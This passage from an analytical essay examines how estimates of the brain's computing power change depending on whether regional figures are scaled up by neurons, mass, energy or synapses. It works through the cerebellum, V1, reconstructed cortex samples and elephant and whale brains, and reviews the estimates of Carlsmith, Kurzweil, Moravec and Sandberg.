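| Granule cells | 69 billion | 4 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Purkinje cells | 14 to 26 million | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1.4 to 5.2 × 10¹² |
| Both | | | 1.7 to 5.5 × 10¹² |

This treats every neuron in the 2009 count as a granule cell and counts each synapse once, under the cell that receives the signal. On these figures, the Purkinje cells receive five to nineteen times as many synapses as all the granule cells together, although the neuron count missed the Purkinje cells entirely.

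AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which would put the cerebellum's share between 0.5 and 3%. It extrapolates this total from about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex. It assumes that the neocortex's share of the brain's synapses lies between its share of the brain's energy use, 44%, and its share of the volume, 80%.

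The cerebellar total is probably too low because it leaves out several less common kinds of cell and the synapses on them. But even if the true number were five times as high, the cerebellum would hold at most about 15% of the brain's synapses. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion that the cerebellum's share of synapses may be much smaller than its share of neurons.

Carlsmith estimates that the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy, because it has about 10% of the brain's mass and, according to a 2012 study by Clare Howarth and colleagues, cerebellar cortex uses less energy per gram than cerebral cortex. The second step is imprecise because Howarth's comparison is between the two cortices, but about half of the 1,233 grams counted as cerebral cortex is white matter, which uses less energy per gram than grey matter.

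The neocortex's 44% share of the brain's energy use allows a rough check. If nearly all of that energy goes to the grey matter, which has 42% of the brain's mass, then a gram of cortical grey matter uses about 5% more energy than the brain's average. If the whole cerebellum used energy at that rate, it would take 11% of the total, and at a lower rate it would take less. So 10% is about right, but these figures don't establish that the cerebellum's share is below 10%.

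The cerebellum therefore has 80% of the brain's neurons, about 10% of its mass and energy use, and probably no more than a few per cent of its synapses. Its share of neurons is much larger than its other shares because a neuron count gives a granule cell with four inputs the same weight as a Purkinje cell with 100,000 or more.

### Kurzweil's estimate from a simulated cerebellum

One of the three estimates in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* starts from the cerebellum. A University of Texas group had simulated a patch of it with about 10,000 neurons. Kurzweil says the simulation took about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. He multiplied this by 100 billion neurons and got 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

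The next table repeats his calculation with other units. At the density of the cerebellum, 10,000 neurons weigh about 22 millionths of a gram. The synapse count above is 24 to 79 synapses per neuron, or 240,000 to 790,000 for the patch.

| Scaling unit | Amount in the patch | Amount in the brain | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Kurzweil's figure | 10⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
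| Neurons, 2009 count | 10⁴ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mass | 0.000022 g | 1,509 g | 7 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses | 2.4 to 7.9 × 10⁵ | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁸ to 1.3 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Scaling by energy would give about the same result as scaling by mass, since the cerebellum has about a tenth of each.

The choice of unit makes no difference to the estimate for the cerebellum itself. Its circuit repeats with little change from one end to the other, so a patch that holds a given fraction of its neurons also holds about the same fraction of its mass and synapses. Any of the units gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole cerebellum. They differ in how much they add for the rest of the brain:

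| Scaling unit | Cerebellum | Rest of the brain | Rest ÷ cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.25 |
| Mass | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| Synapses | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 30 to 190 |

So by scaling with neurons, Kurzweil in effect assumed that vision, language, planning and everything else outside the cerebellum take only a quarter as much computing as the cerebellum. This is hard to believe. Dividing AI Impacts' estimate of neocortical synapses by the 2009 neuron count gives about 8,600 synapses per cortical neuron, at least a hundred times the average in the cerebellum. A program that can update a granule cell with 10,000 calculations per second has very few inputs to add up, but the same rate would allow only about one calculation per second for each synapse on a cortical neuron.

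Kurzweil's 10,000 calculations per neuron reflect how much detail the Texas group chose to model. A program that updates each neuron a thousand times a second, with ten calculations per update, would use 10,000 a second whether or not the neuron needs updating that often. If many of the group's calculations were unnecessary, 10¹⁵ could still be enough for the whole brain, but only because the overestimate for the cerebellum made up for an underestimate elsewhere.

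The patch is also too small to work as real cerebellar tissue does. By the figures above, the human cerebellum has between about 2,700 and 4,900 granule cells for each Purkinje cell. *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* puts the ratio at about 2,700 in one-year-olds. A patch of 10,000 neurons would then contain two to four Purkinje cells. In living tissue, each Purkinje cell receives most of its 100,000 or more synapses from granule cells, and each granule cell usually makes only one or two of them. The patch therefore has perhaps a tenth of the granule cells that one Purkinje cell needs. A simulation of this size must either give its Purkinje cells fewer inputs or use the same inputs repeatedly. If it gave them fewer, it used more compute per synapse than assumed in the table, and the estimate by synapses should be higher still.

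### Leaving the cerebellum out

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested to Carlsmith that some tasks might not need the cerebellum. If so, an estimate for those tasks could leave out the four-fifths of the brain's neurons that are in the cerebellum.

The main evidence comes from the very few people born without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. Some reportedly have only mild intellectual impairment or none. Others have severe cognitive impairments, and many have trouble controlling their movements. Carlsmith quotes the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a US patient organisation, which mentions reports of people with no symptoms but adds that other researchers dispute these reports.

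Carlsmith doubts that this justifies cutting the estimate by 80%, partly because the cerebellum has a much smaller share of the brain's mass, volume and energy use than of its neurons. More important to him, he wants an estimate that covers every task a brain can do, and he thinks some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, depend on the cerebellum. The impairments of people without a cerebellum also suggest this. He would also find it surprising if evolution had kept a large structure that uses energy but does nothing necessary.

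He gives the same reply to other cases in which people do well with much of their brain missing. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to stop severe seizures. In a 2004 study of 71 such patients by Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 for whom the researchers report a comparison. The treated hemisphere was usually working badly before surgery, so a small change in IQ is weak evidence of how much a healthy one contributes.

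Carlsmith's reply is convincing for an estimate that covers every human task, but less so for a narrower list, such as conversation or mathematics. One well-documented person who can do a task without a cerebellum is enough to show that the rest of a human brain can do it. The disputed cases of people with no symptoms aren't needed, because someone with poor coordination may still reason normally. But the rest of that person's brain developed without a cerebellum and may have taken over some of its work, so the case doesn't show what the cerebellum contributes in other people.

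Leaving out the cerebellum lowers the whole-brain estimate by an amount that depends on the scaling unit. The estimate falls by 80% when scaled by neurons, by about 10% when scaled by mass or energy, and probably by no more than a few per cent when scaled by synapses. Carlsmith remarks that reductions of this kind are unlikely to reach a factor of ten, and the largest of these is a factor of five.

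For a typical cortical region, leaving out the cerebellum reduces the gap between estimates scaled by mass and by neuron count from a factor of four to about 5%. The rest of the brain has 17 billion neurons in 1,355 grams, or 12.6 million per gram, close to the cortex's 13.3 million. This holds only if white matter is included in both the region's mass and the brain's, and if the region has the cortex's average neuron density.

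Excluding the cerebellum has the opposite effect on estimates scaled from the retina, moving them further apart. Moravec's billion operations per second, scaled up from the retina's processing layers alone, gave 1.3 × 10¹³ by mass and 9 × 10¹² by neurons. Without the cerebellum, the estimates are 1.1 × 10¹³ by mass and 1.7 × 10¹² by neurons, which is more than six times lower. The whole-brain estimates were close because the cerebellum's granule cells raise the brain's average neuron density to nearly that of the retina's processing layers, although neither the cerebellum nor the cortex has a density close to that of those layers.

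## How much do neuron and synapse densities differ within the cortex?

With the cerebellum excluded, scaling by mass and scaling by neurons give the same estimate for a cortical region of average neuron density. V1, the part of the cortex that estimators most often compare with image-recognition software, does not have average neuron density.

In 2016, Christine Collins and colleagues published neuron counts for one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's cortex. Carlsmith cites their comparison of V1 with four other areas. Neuron density in V1 was 1.2 times that in V2, the next visual area, and 2.1 times that in somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals. The ratio was 3.3 for motor cortex and 3.5 for premotor cortex, which helps plan movements.

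*Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* gives absolute figures for an owl monkey:

| Part of the cortex | Neurons per gram | Neurons under each mm² of surface |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 96.7 million | 159,000 |
| Primary motor cortex | 41 million | 50,000 |
| Whole cortex | 55.6 million | 106,000 |

If a program matched this monkey's V1, scaling its compute up to the whole cortex by neuron count would give 57% of the estimate from scaling by mass (55.6 ÷ 96.7). Scaling by surface area would give an estimate between the two, because a square millimetre of V1 weighs about 15 to 20% less than one of average cortex.

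Neuron density changes gradually across the cortex. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* models this change in galagos, macaques and baboons as a gradient across the cortical sheet, with the highest densities at the back of the brain, where V1 lies. *Ubiquitous lognormal distribution of neuron densities in mammalian cerebral cortex* compares areas in seven species, including humans, and finds that most areas have fairly similar densities while a few are much denser. These few raise the average, so most areas are less dense than average.

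### Neurons in human V1 and temporal cortex

The usual count for human V1, 140 million neurons per hemisphere, dates from 1995. Carlsmith suspects this is too low, possibly by a factor of ten, because newer methods have given much higher counts for V1 in chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller. Collins and colleagues found 737 million neurons in V1 in one chimpanzee hemisphere. Carlsmith also cites a 2014 figure of 675 million, which he takes to cover both hemispheres.

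That reading is probably wrong. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (2014) reports 658 million neurons from flattened and broken-down V1 tissue, and 695 million from sliced tissue. The same tissue can't go through both procedures, so each number is almost certainly for one hemisphere. If so, both studies give a total of about 1.4 billion neurons for a chimpanzee's V1.

Carlsmith estimates the number of neurons in human V2 by doubling the chimpanzee count, assuming that V2 has a similar share of the cortex's neurons in both species. Doubling the chimpanzee V1 count gives 2.8 billion, ten times the 1995 figure of 280 million for both hemispheres.

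The size of human V1 suggests a smaller correction. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts its volume at 11 cm³. With the 1995 count of 280 million neurons, V1 would have about 25 million per gram, roughly the average for human cortical grey matter (26 million). That would be odd, because V1 is much denser than average in other primates. But 2.8 billion neurons would make it ten times as dense as the average, and the largest ratio in the chimpanzee was 3.5, measured against one of the sparsest areas. If human V1 is 1.7 times as dense as the cortical average, as in the owl monkey, it has about 500 million neurons. At 3.5 times the average, it has about a billion. So the 1995 count is more likely to be low by a factor of two to four than by a factor of ten, if the volume is about right. Human V1 probably did not grow in proportion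 to the rest of the cortex.

The most detailed measurement of human association cortex comes from the middle temporal gyrus, a fold of the temporal lobe on the side of the brain. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in a sample from this area. It puts this about a third below earlier counts from light microscopy, implying that those were near 24,000. The sample runs from the surface of the cortex into the white matter, which has few neurons, so its density should be somewhat lower than that of grey matter alone.

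If V1 has 500 million to a billion neurons, its density is 45,000 to 91,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. That is two to six times the density of the temporal cortex, similar to the differences in the chimpanzee cortex.

### Synapses per cubic millimetre

Counts of synapses vary less. A research group in Madrid has measured several human cortical areas with the same technique, in which an ion beam shaves off a very thin layer of tissue, an electron microscope images the fresh surface, and the cycle repeats. Software stacks the images into a block in which the researchers can count each synapse once. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* collects the group's results for layer III, one of the cortex's six layers:

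| Area | Role | Synapses per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (V1) | Primary, vision | 450 million |
| 3b | Primary, touch | 440 million |
| 21 (middle temporal) | Association | 490 million |
| 24 (anterior cingulate) | Association | 490 million |
| 38 (temporal pole) | Association | 540 to 760 million |

The highest synapse density is 1.7 times the lowest, and without area 38 the range is about 11%. *Volume electron microscopy analysis of synapses in primary regions* describes the comparison in more detail, based on 9,690 reconstructed synapses. It finds that synapse density can distinguish one area from another, but that the differences don't follow the division between primary and association cortex. In a 2024 conference abstract, *3D ultrastructural contributions to the connectivity of the human cerebral cortex*, Cano-Astorga, Plaza-Alonso and colleagues report that the primary motor cortex (area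 4) has the lowest density of the areas they compared.

Synapse density in layer III may not be representative of the other five layers. In the entorhinal cortex, which connects the cortex with the hippocampus, the same group found an average of 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre but only about 350 million in two of the deep layers. Neuron counts can't be used to estimate synapse density in the missing layers either, because *Volume electron microscopy of the distribution of synapses in the neuropil* (Santuy, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2017) found no clear relation between neuron density and synapse density across the layers of a rat's somatosensory cortex.

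If synapse density is nearly constant across the cortex while neuron density varies, neurons must have more synapses on average where they are less densely packed. Dividing the Madrid group's synapse densities by the neuron densities above gives roughly 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron in human V1 and 20,000 to 31,000 in the middle temporal gyrus. The absolute numbers are uncertain because they apply one layer's synapse density to the whole thickness of the cortex. The ratio between the two areas, somewhere from two to six, is a little more reliable.

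Counts of dendritic spines, the small knobs on a neuron's dendrites where most of its excitatory synapses form, show the same trend. Pyramidal cells are the cortex's main excitatory neurons. The neuroscientist Guy Elston, who filled thousands of individual cells with dye, reported in 2003 that pyramidal cells in the primate prefrontal cortex have on average up to 23 times as many spines as those in V1. *Cortical Synapse Density*, from the human origins research centre CARTA, also notes a substantial increase in spine density in area 10, at the front of the brain.

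If synapses per cubic millimetre differ by a factor of at most 1.7 and neurons per cubic millimetre by a factor of at most 3.5, synapses per neuron can differ by a factor of at most about six, so Elston's factor of 23 can't apply to the tissue as a whole. His figure is larger because it is an upper extreme for one type of cell, while a tissue count averages over every neuron.

### Two reconstructed pieces of cortex

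Two recent projects each counted both neurons and synapses in a single piece of tissue, which avoids combining counts from different brains. Shapson-Coe and colleagues used tissue that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. They cut it into about 5,000 slices, each 34 nanometres thick, and imaged them with an electron microscope. Software then traced the cells from slice to slice and marked the synapses. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, used a similar method on one mouse, after recording how its neurons responded to films.

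| | Human temporal cortex | Mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | 0.93 mm³ |
| Synapses detected | 150 million | 524 million |
| Synapses per mm³ | 143 million | 565 million |
| Neurons | 16,087 | 84,035, in the larger of two parts |
| Synapses per neuron | 9,300 | 4,000 |

The researchers reconstructed the two parts of the mouse volume separately. The last figure for the mouse is the larger part's 337 million synapses divided by its 84,035 neurons. Correcting for detection errors raises the ratios only slightly, to about 9,500 for the human and about 4,300 for the mouse.

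The larger part of the mouse sample contains about 65% of the slices, or 0.6 mm³, which gives a density of about 140,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. That is nearly nine times the human density, but the mouse has only four times as many synapses per cubic millimetre, so synapse density again varies less than neuron density. This is weak evidence about differences between cortical areas, because the samples also come from different species. Shapson-Coe and colleagues note that even the mouse's association cortex has almost ten times as many neurons per cubic millimetre as their human sample.

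The two human measurements are harder to reconcile. In the middle temporal gyrus, much of which is area 21, the Madrid group found 490 million synapses per cubic millimetre and the reconstruction found 143 million. Some of the gap must come from the white matter and cell bodies in the reconstructed sample, which the Madrid group's blocks largely exclude. But the two methods also differ in how they classify synapses. A third of synapses in the reconstruction are classified as inhibitory, while the Madrid group, which uses the shape of the synapse, finds about 6% in the entorhinal cortex and reports similar proportions in all the areas it has studied.

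Two methods applied to roughly the same place give results that differ by more than a factor of three, about twice the largest difference between areas measured with one method. Anyone scaling by synapses should therefore use the same method for the region and the whole brain.

### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith's visual estimate starts from software that labels photographs. Such programs somewhat resemble the visual cortex. Their early layers contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many V1 neurons do. In a 2019 study by Santiago Cadena and colleagues, a network trained to classify images accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons.

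Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a small image classifier of that period. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, its five best guesses include the right label 95% of the time, which is about as well as a person does. It takes 10⁹ operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the starting figure is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The visual cortex obviously does more than label photographs, and people are better at labelling than the classifier in several ways. Carlsmith adds a number for each problem:

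**whole-brain compute = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × *f* ÷ (*p* × *s*)**

Here *s* is the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons, *p* is the fraction of the visual cortex's capacity used for tasks like classification, and *f* is the extra compute needed to classify as well as a person. He found no good neuron count for the whole visual cortex and took *s* to be 1 to 10%. Ten percent of the brain's neurons would be more than half of those in the cortex, which he thinks is too high.

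| Case | *p* | *f* | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The lower values of *f* have some basis. The optic nerve has a million fibres and the classifier has about 150,000 inputs, which suggests a factor of roughly ten. A larger network that performed better on unfamiliar photographs needed about 100 times the compute. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the value of 1,000.

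He roughly calculates *p* from Cadena's data. In about half of the recorded V1 neurons, the image explained around 28% of the variation in firing, and classifiers could predict about half of that. Multiplying these three fractions gives 7%. His own figure of 1% of V1 is lower. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and doubts that the fraction has a clear meaning.

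### The same estimate with other units

Carlsmith notes that the visual cortex's share may be larger by volume, weight, energy or synapses than by neurons, but he doesn't work out the results. The high case is the easiest to redo because it depends only on V1, whose volume can stand in for the missing counts. The inputs for the calculation below are:

- **Mass.** V1's 11 cm³ weighs about 11 grams, or 1.75% of the cortex's 630 grams of grey matter. Giving it the same share of the white matter, and multiplying by the cortex's 82% of brain mass, makes 1.4% of the brain.
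- **Cortical area.** If V1 is lighter per square millimetre than average cortex, as in the owl monkey, it covers about 2.1% of the cortical surface. The rest of the brain has no cortical area, so this unit can give an estimate only for the cortex. Adding the rest by mass brings V1's share down to 1.7%.
- **Synapses.** If V1 has the cortex's average synapse density, it has 1.75% of the cortex's synapses. AI Impacts' figures put 44 to 80% of the brain's synapses in the neocortex, so V1 has 0.8 to 1.4% of the brain's total.

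With *p* at 1% of V1 and *f* at 1,000, as in Carlsmith's high case, the results are:

| Scaling unit | V1's share of the brain | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Change from a 0.3% neuron share | Change from a 3% neuron share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Carlsmith's range | 0.3 to 3% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | | |
| Neurons, 500 million to 1 billion | 0.6 to 1.2% | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 to 4 times lower | 2.6 to 5 times higher |
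| Mass | 1.4% | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 5 times lower | 2 times higher |
| Cortical area, rest by mass | 1.7% | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 times lower | 1.8 times higher |
| Synapses | 0.8 to 1.4% | 7 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 to 5 times lower | 2 to 4 times higher |

Switching from neurons to mass lowers the whole-brain estimate if the 1995 count of V1's neurons is right, but raises it if the true count is ten times as high. At 500 million neurons, the switch lowers the estimate by a factor of 2.5, and at a billion it hardly changes it. Carlsmith expected larger shares, and so lower estimates, but this holds only for the lower counts. V1 has more neurons per gram than the rest of the cortex, which partly offsets the effect of the cerebellum's large neuron count.

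The synapse row takes V1's share of the cortex from its volume rather than a direct count. Multiplying the Madrid group's density of 450 million synapses per cubic millimetre by V1's volume gives 5 × 10¹² synapses, or 1.5 to 2.8% of AI Impacts' total for the brain. Using this share would halve the estimate, but only because the two counts come from different methods.

Carlsmith's ranges imply that V1 is 30% of the visual cortex. If that proportion holds for the other units, the changes in the table also apply to his low and middle cases. The visual cortex would then be 4.8% of the brain by mass, and the three estimates would become 2 × 10¹³, 2 × 10¹⁵ and 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The first two may be slightly too high because V1 has a higher neuron density than its neighbours, so it probably makes up less of the visual cortex by mass than by neurons.

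The LessWrong post makes a simpler calculation with a much larger classifier, CoAtNet-7, which takes 2.6 × 10¹² operations per image. Assuming ten images a second and that V1 holds 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the post estimates 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Its own table lists V1 as 1% of the brain by volume, and scaling by volume would have given 2.6 × 10¹⁵, about a third as much. The table also lists V1's power use as 0.18 watts. Scaling by power, using Aiello's 14.6 watts for the whole brain, gives 2.1 × 10¹⁵. If V1 has a billion neurons, scaling by neurons gives 2.2 × 10¹⁵, close to the other two estimates.

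The post treats the classifier as doing everything V1 does, with no correction like Carlsmith's *p* or *f*. Its author came to doubt this while writing, since human vision has a far higher resolution, combines glimpses from moving eyes into one picture and follows motion. Without those corrections, the result depends heavily on the choice of program. Using EfficientNet-B2 instead of CoAtNet-7 would lower the whole-brain estimate by a factor of 2,600, to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, whereas changing the scaling unit changes the post's estimate by a factor of three or four.

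## Which scaling unit is the best stand-in for computation?

A good scaling unit represents the same amount of compute in every brain region. Nobody has yet tested this directly by comparing two regions with different compositions, so arguments about which unit to use rely on indirect evidence, mostly about how much energy brain tissue uses and how species with differently structured brains compare.

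### Volume and mass

In a March 1998 reply to Sandberg, Moravec argued for scaling by volume because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice as large, with the same materials and energy. He therefore expected brain structures to maximize useful computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. On this view, each of the retina's small, closely packed neurons computes less than a typical brain neuron, so scaling up from the retina by neuron count underestimates the brain's computing power.

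He gave the example of one neuron with 10,000 synapses, which might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. The single neuron has four times as many synapses as the 50 combined, so the example doesn't support counting synapses either.

Sandberg objected that "volume cannot be compared due to the differences in tissue structure and constraints". He pointed out that the retina has to be a flat sheet, which lengthens the distances between its cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might do much more computing in the same space. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons.

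If a cubic centimetre of cortex computes more than a cubic centimetre of retina, as his objection implies, scaling by volume underestimates the brain's computation. But his alternative, scaling by neurons, gives an even lower estimate.

Another estimate in the same comment was far higher. Sandberg grouped the cortex's neurons, which he put at 30 billion, into columns of about 100. He took the number of columns to be about 10⁸ and assumed that each connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Thirty billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10⁸, and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so the unrounded total would be 9 × 10¹⁶. This calculation counts connections, so it is closer to scaling by synapses than by neurons.

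Moravec replied that counting switching events is of little use, because the amount of useful computation each one contributes depends heavily on the circuit's structure. But he allowed that compute per volume may vary. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, the retina may have evolved to fit more computation into a given volume than ordinary brain tissue does. His estimate for the brain would then be too high. It would be too low if the rest of the brain, which does not have to be transparent, evolved better designs.

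Later measurements contradict Moravec's claim that two small neurons use as much energy as one large one. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) combined published rates of glucose use with neuron counts for mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Glucose use per neuron, averaged over the whole brain, did not rise with neuron size and varied only 1.4-fold across the six species, while brain mass varied more than 3,600-fold. A large neuron in one species therefore uses about as much energy as a small one in another, and two small ones use about twice as much.

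Within a single brain, though, energy use per neuron varies widely. In the same data, a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses on average 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. A gram of human cerebellum also has about 17 times as many neurons as a gram of cortical grey matter (448 million against 26 million), so the two differences cancel. Multiplying Herculano-Houzel's averages by the human densities gives about 0.39 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute in both tissues. The exact match is luck, because those averages cover six species and have a spread of a third or more, but a large difference per gram looks unlikely. Scaling up from a region compares parts of one human brain, so this is the relevant result, and it fits Moravec's premise well.

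Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, gives a structural reason to expect something similar within the cortex. Across mammals, dendrite thickness, spine length and average synapse size show no clear trend with brain size. In the mouse and the cat, axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the cortex's volume. A larger cortical neuron then differs from a smaller one mostly in having longer wiring and more synapses along it, so a cubic millimetre should hold similar amounts of wiring and synapses whether it contains many small neurons or a few large ones.

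Karbowski also finds no trend in the number of synapses per cubic millimetre, which averages about 500 million in adult mammals. The number still varies about fourfold across the eight species in his table, from 270 million in the cat and the echidna to 1.1 billion in the dolphin. Different teams made these counts, so some of the variation probably comes from their methods.

The weak step in Moravec's argument is the inference that brain tissue requiring equal resources does equal computation. Selection acts on the tissue's value to the animal. A brainstem circuit that keeps the animal breathing may do very little computing per gram and still be worth far more than the resources it uses. Evolution could therefore have equalized the value of an extra gram across regions while leaving computation per gram very uneven.

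Scaling by mass also counts white matter, which holds few synapses. The human brain has about 600 grams of it beneath the cortex, 40% of the brain's mass. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, finds that as brains get larger, energy use per unit of volume falls faster in white matter, with an exponent of about −0.25, than in many other brain structures, where the exponent is about −0.15.

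The retina normally contains no white matter, so scaling up from it by mass counts the brain's long-distance wiring as if it did as much computation per gram as processing tissue. Leaving out the brain's 600 grams of white matter lowers the factor for the retina's processing layers from 12,500 to about 7,500. This correction is small compared with the disagreement over how much a retina weighs.

### Neurons

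Neurons are a practical scaling unit because each one has its own output, which makes it a natural thing to count, and because researchers can count them far more easily than synapses.

Birds give the best reason to prefer neurons to mass. *Investigation of structural and neurobiochemical differences in brains*, a study of hens, cites counts by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues in which parrot and songbird brains had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. In parrots, many of these neurons are in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. Parrots are clever for animals with such small brains, which a comparison by mass would not reflect.

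The African elephant is a harder case for neuron counts. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of one adult male and counted its cells. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the same method on the right half of one whale's brain and doubled the results. The table compares both animals with the human figures from 2009.

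| | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1,509 g | 4,619 g | 2,684 g |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion | 57.5 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion (80%) | 251 billion (97.5%) | 54.2 billion (94%) |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Grey matter of the cortex | about 630 g | 1,432 g | 1,137 g |

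If compute scaled with the total number of neurons or with brain mass, an elephant's brain would need three times as much as a human's. Scaling by cortical synapses would also put the elephant ahead, with 2.3 times as many as a human if synapses are equally dense in the two species. Of the quantities compared here, only the number of cortical neurons is higher in humans than in either animal.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. They had earlier proposed counting neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. The elephant does not fit that proposal, because it has 256 billion neurons in the two structures and humans have 85 billion, so it supports a narrower hypothesis than their original one. The elephant has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with the usual four. They suggest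 that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk, or from the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

An elephant's cerebellum may do an enormous amount of computing to control the trunk without making the animal any better at the problems people use to judge intelligence. So total neuron count could still be a fair guide to how much computing a brain does, even though it is a poor guide to intelligence across species. Cortical neurons can't be the scaling unit for an estimate that starts from the retina or the cerebellum, because neither contains any.

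The whale figures are in dispute. A 2007 count from slices of tissue gave the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new figure. Similar work on the pilot whale, a large dolphin, gave more than 37 billion, over twice the human number. If these counts are right, humans do not rank first even by number of cortical neurons.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier teams sampled too little of the cortex. They note that their own count of 3.2 billion is close to the 3.4 billion they would predict for a non-primate cortex of that mass. But that prediction is based on counts made with the same method, so it would share any error in the method. For the human cortex, the larger slice-based count is only about 30% above the 2009 figure, so the choice of method alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Insufficient sampling is a plausible explanation, but half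 of one brain is little evidence on which to settle the question.

For scaling between regions of the human brain, Herculano-Houzel's energy figures are a stronger objection to neuron counts than the elephant example. A neuron count gives a granule cell the same weight as a cortical neuron that uses 17 times as much glucose. Energy use per neuron is nearly constant across species, but that figure is an average over whole brains, nearly all of which mix the two kinds of cell in similar proportions. It is not constant across the regions that the method has to compare.

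### Synapses

The best argument for synapses comes from how artificial neural networks use computing power. Carlsmith estimates the number of operations in a network that Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the output of primate retinal cells. An image patch of 31 by 31 pixels feeds 50 artificial neurons, which takes 48,050 connections. A second layer of 50 adds about 5,000 more. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, so the network does about 100,000 operations at every time step, though it has only 100 artificial neurons. Nearly all of these operations come from the connections, and adding neurons without adding connections would hardly change the total.

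If synapses are the brain's version of these connections, compute should scale with the number of synapses. Most of Carlsmith's estimates that model the brain's cells directly also depend mainly on how many synapses there are and how often signals reach them.

The comparison holds only if synapses are about equally active everywhere. Batty's network uses every connection at every step, 1,200 times a second. A synapse passes a signal only when a pulse arrives, and neurons in different places fire at different rates. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, fits a model to data on energy use and synapse density, and estimates average rates of about 0.2 pulses a second for the monkey's visual cortex and between 1 and 2.3 for the cat's. These rates were not recorded directly, but they suggest that two tissues with similar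 synapse counts could do quite different amounts of work.

Individual synapses also differ in size by a factor of about 30 within a single cortical area, according to Karbowski's 2014 review. This variation matters less for scaling because a cubic millimetre contains hundreds of millions of synapses, so the differences average out unless synapses in one region are generally larger or smaller than those in another.

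Synapses are hard to count consistently. Karbowski's 2012 paper collects published figures for the adult rat, which give 1.35 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in the parietal cortex and 295 million in the visual cortex, although energy use in the two areas is almost identical. Either a parietal synapse uses about a fifth as much energy as a visual one, or the two laboratories counted different things. The second explanation seems more likely, because the two counts for the human temporal lobe also differ widely.

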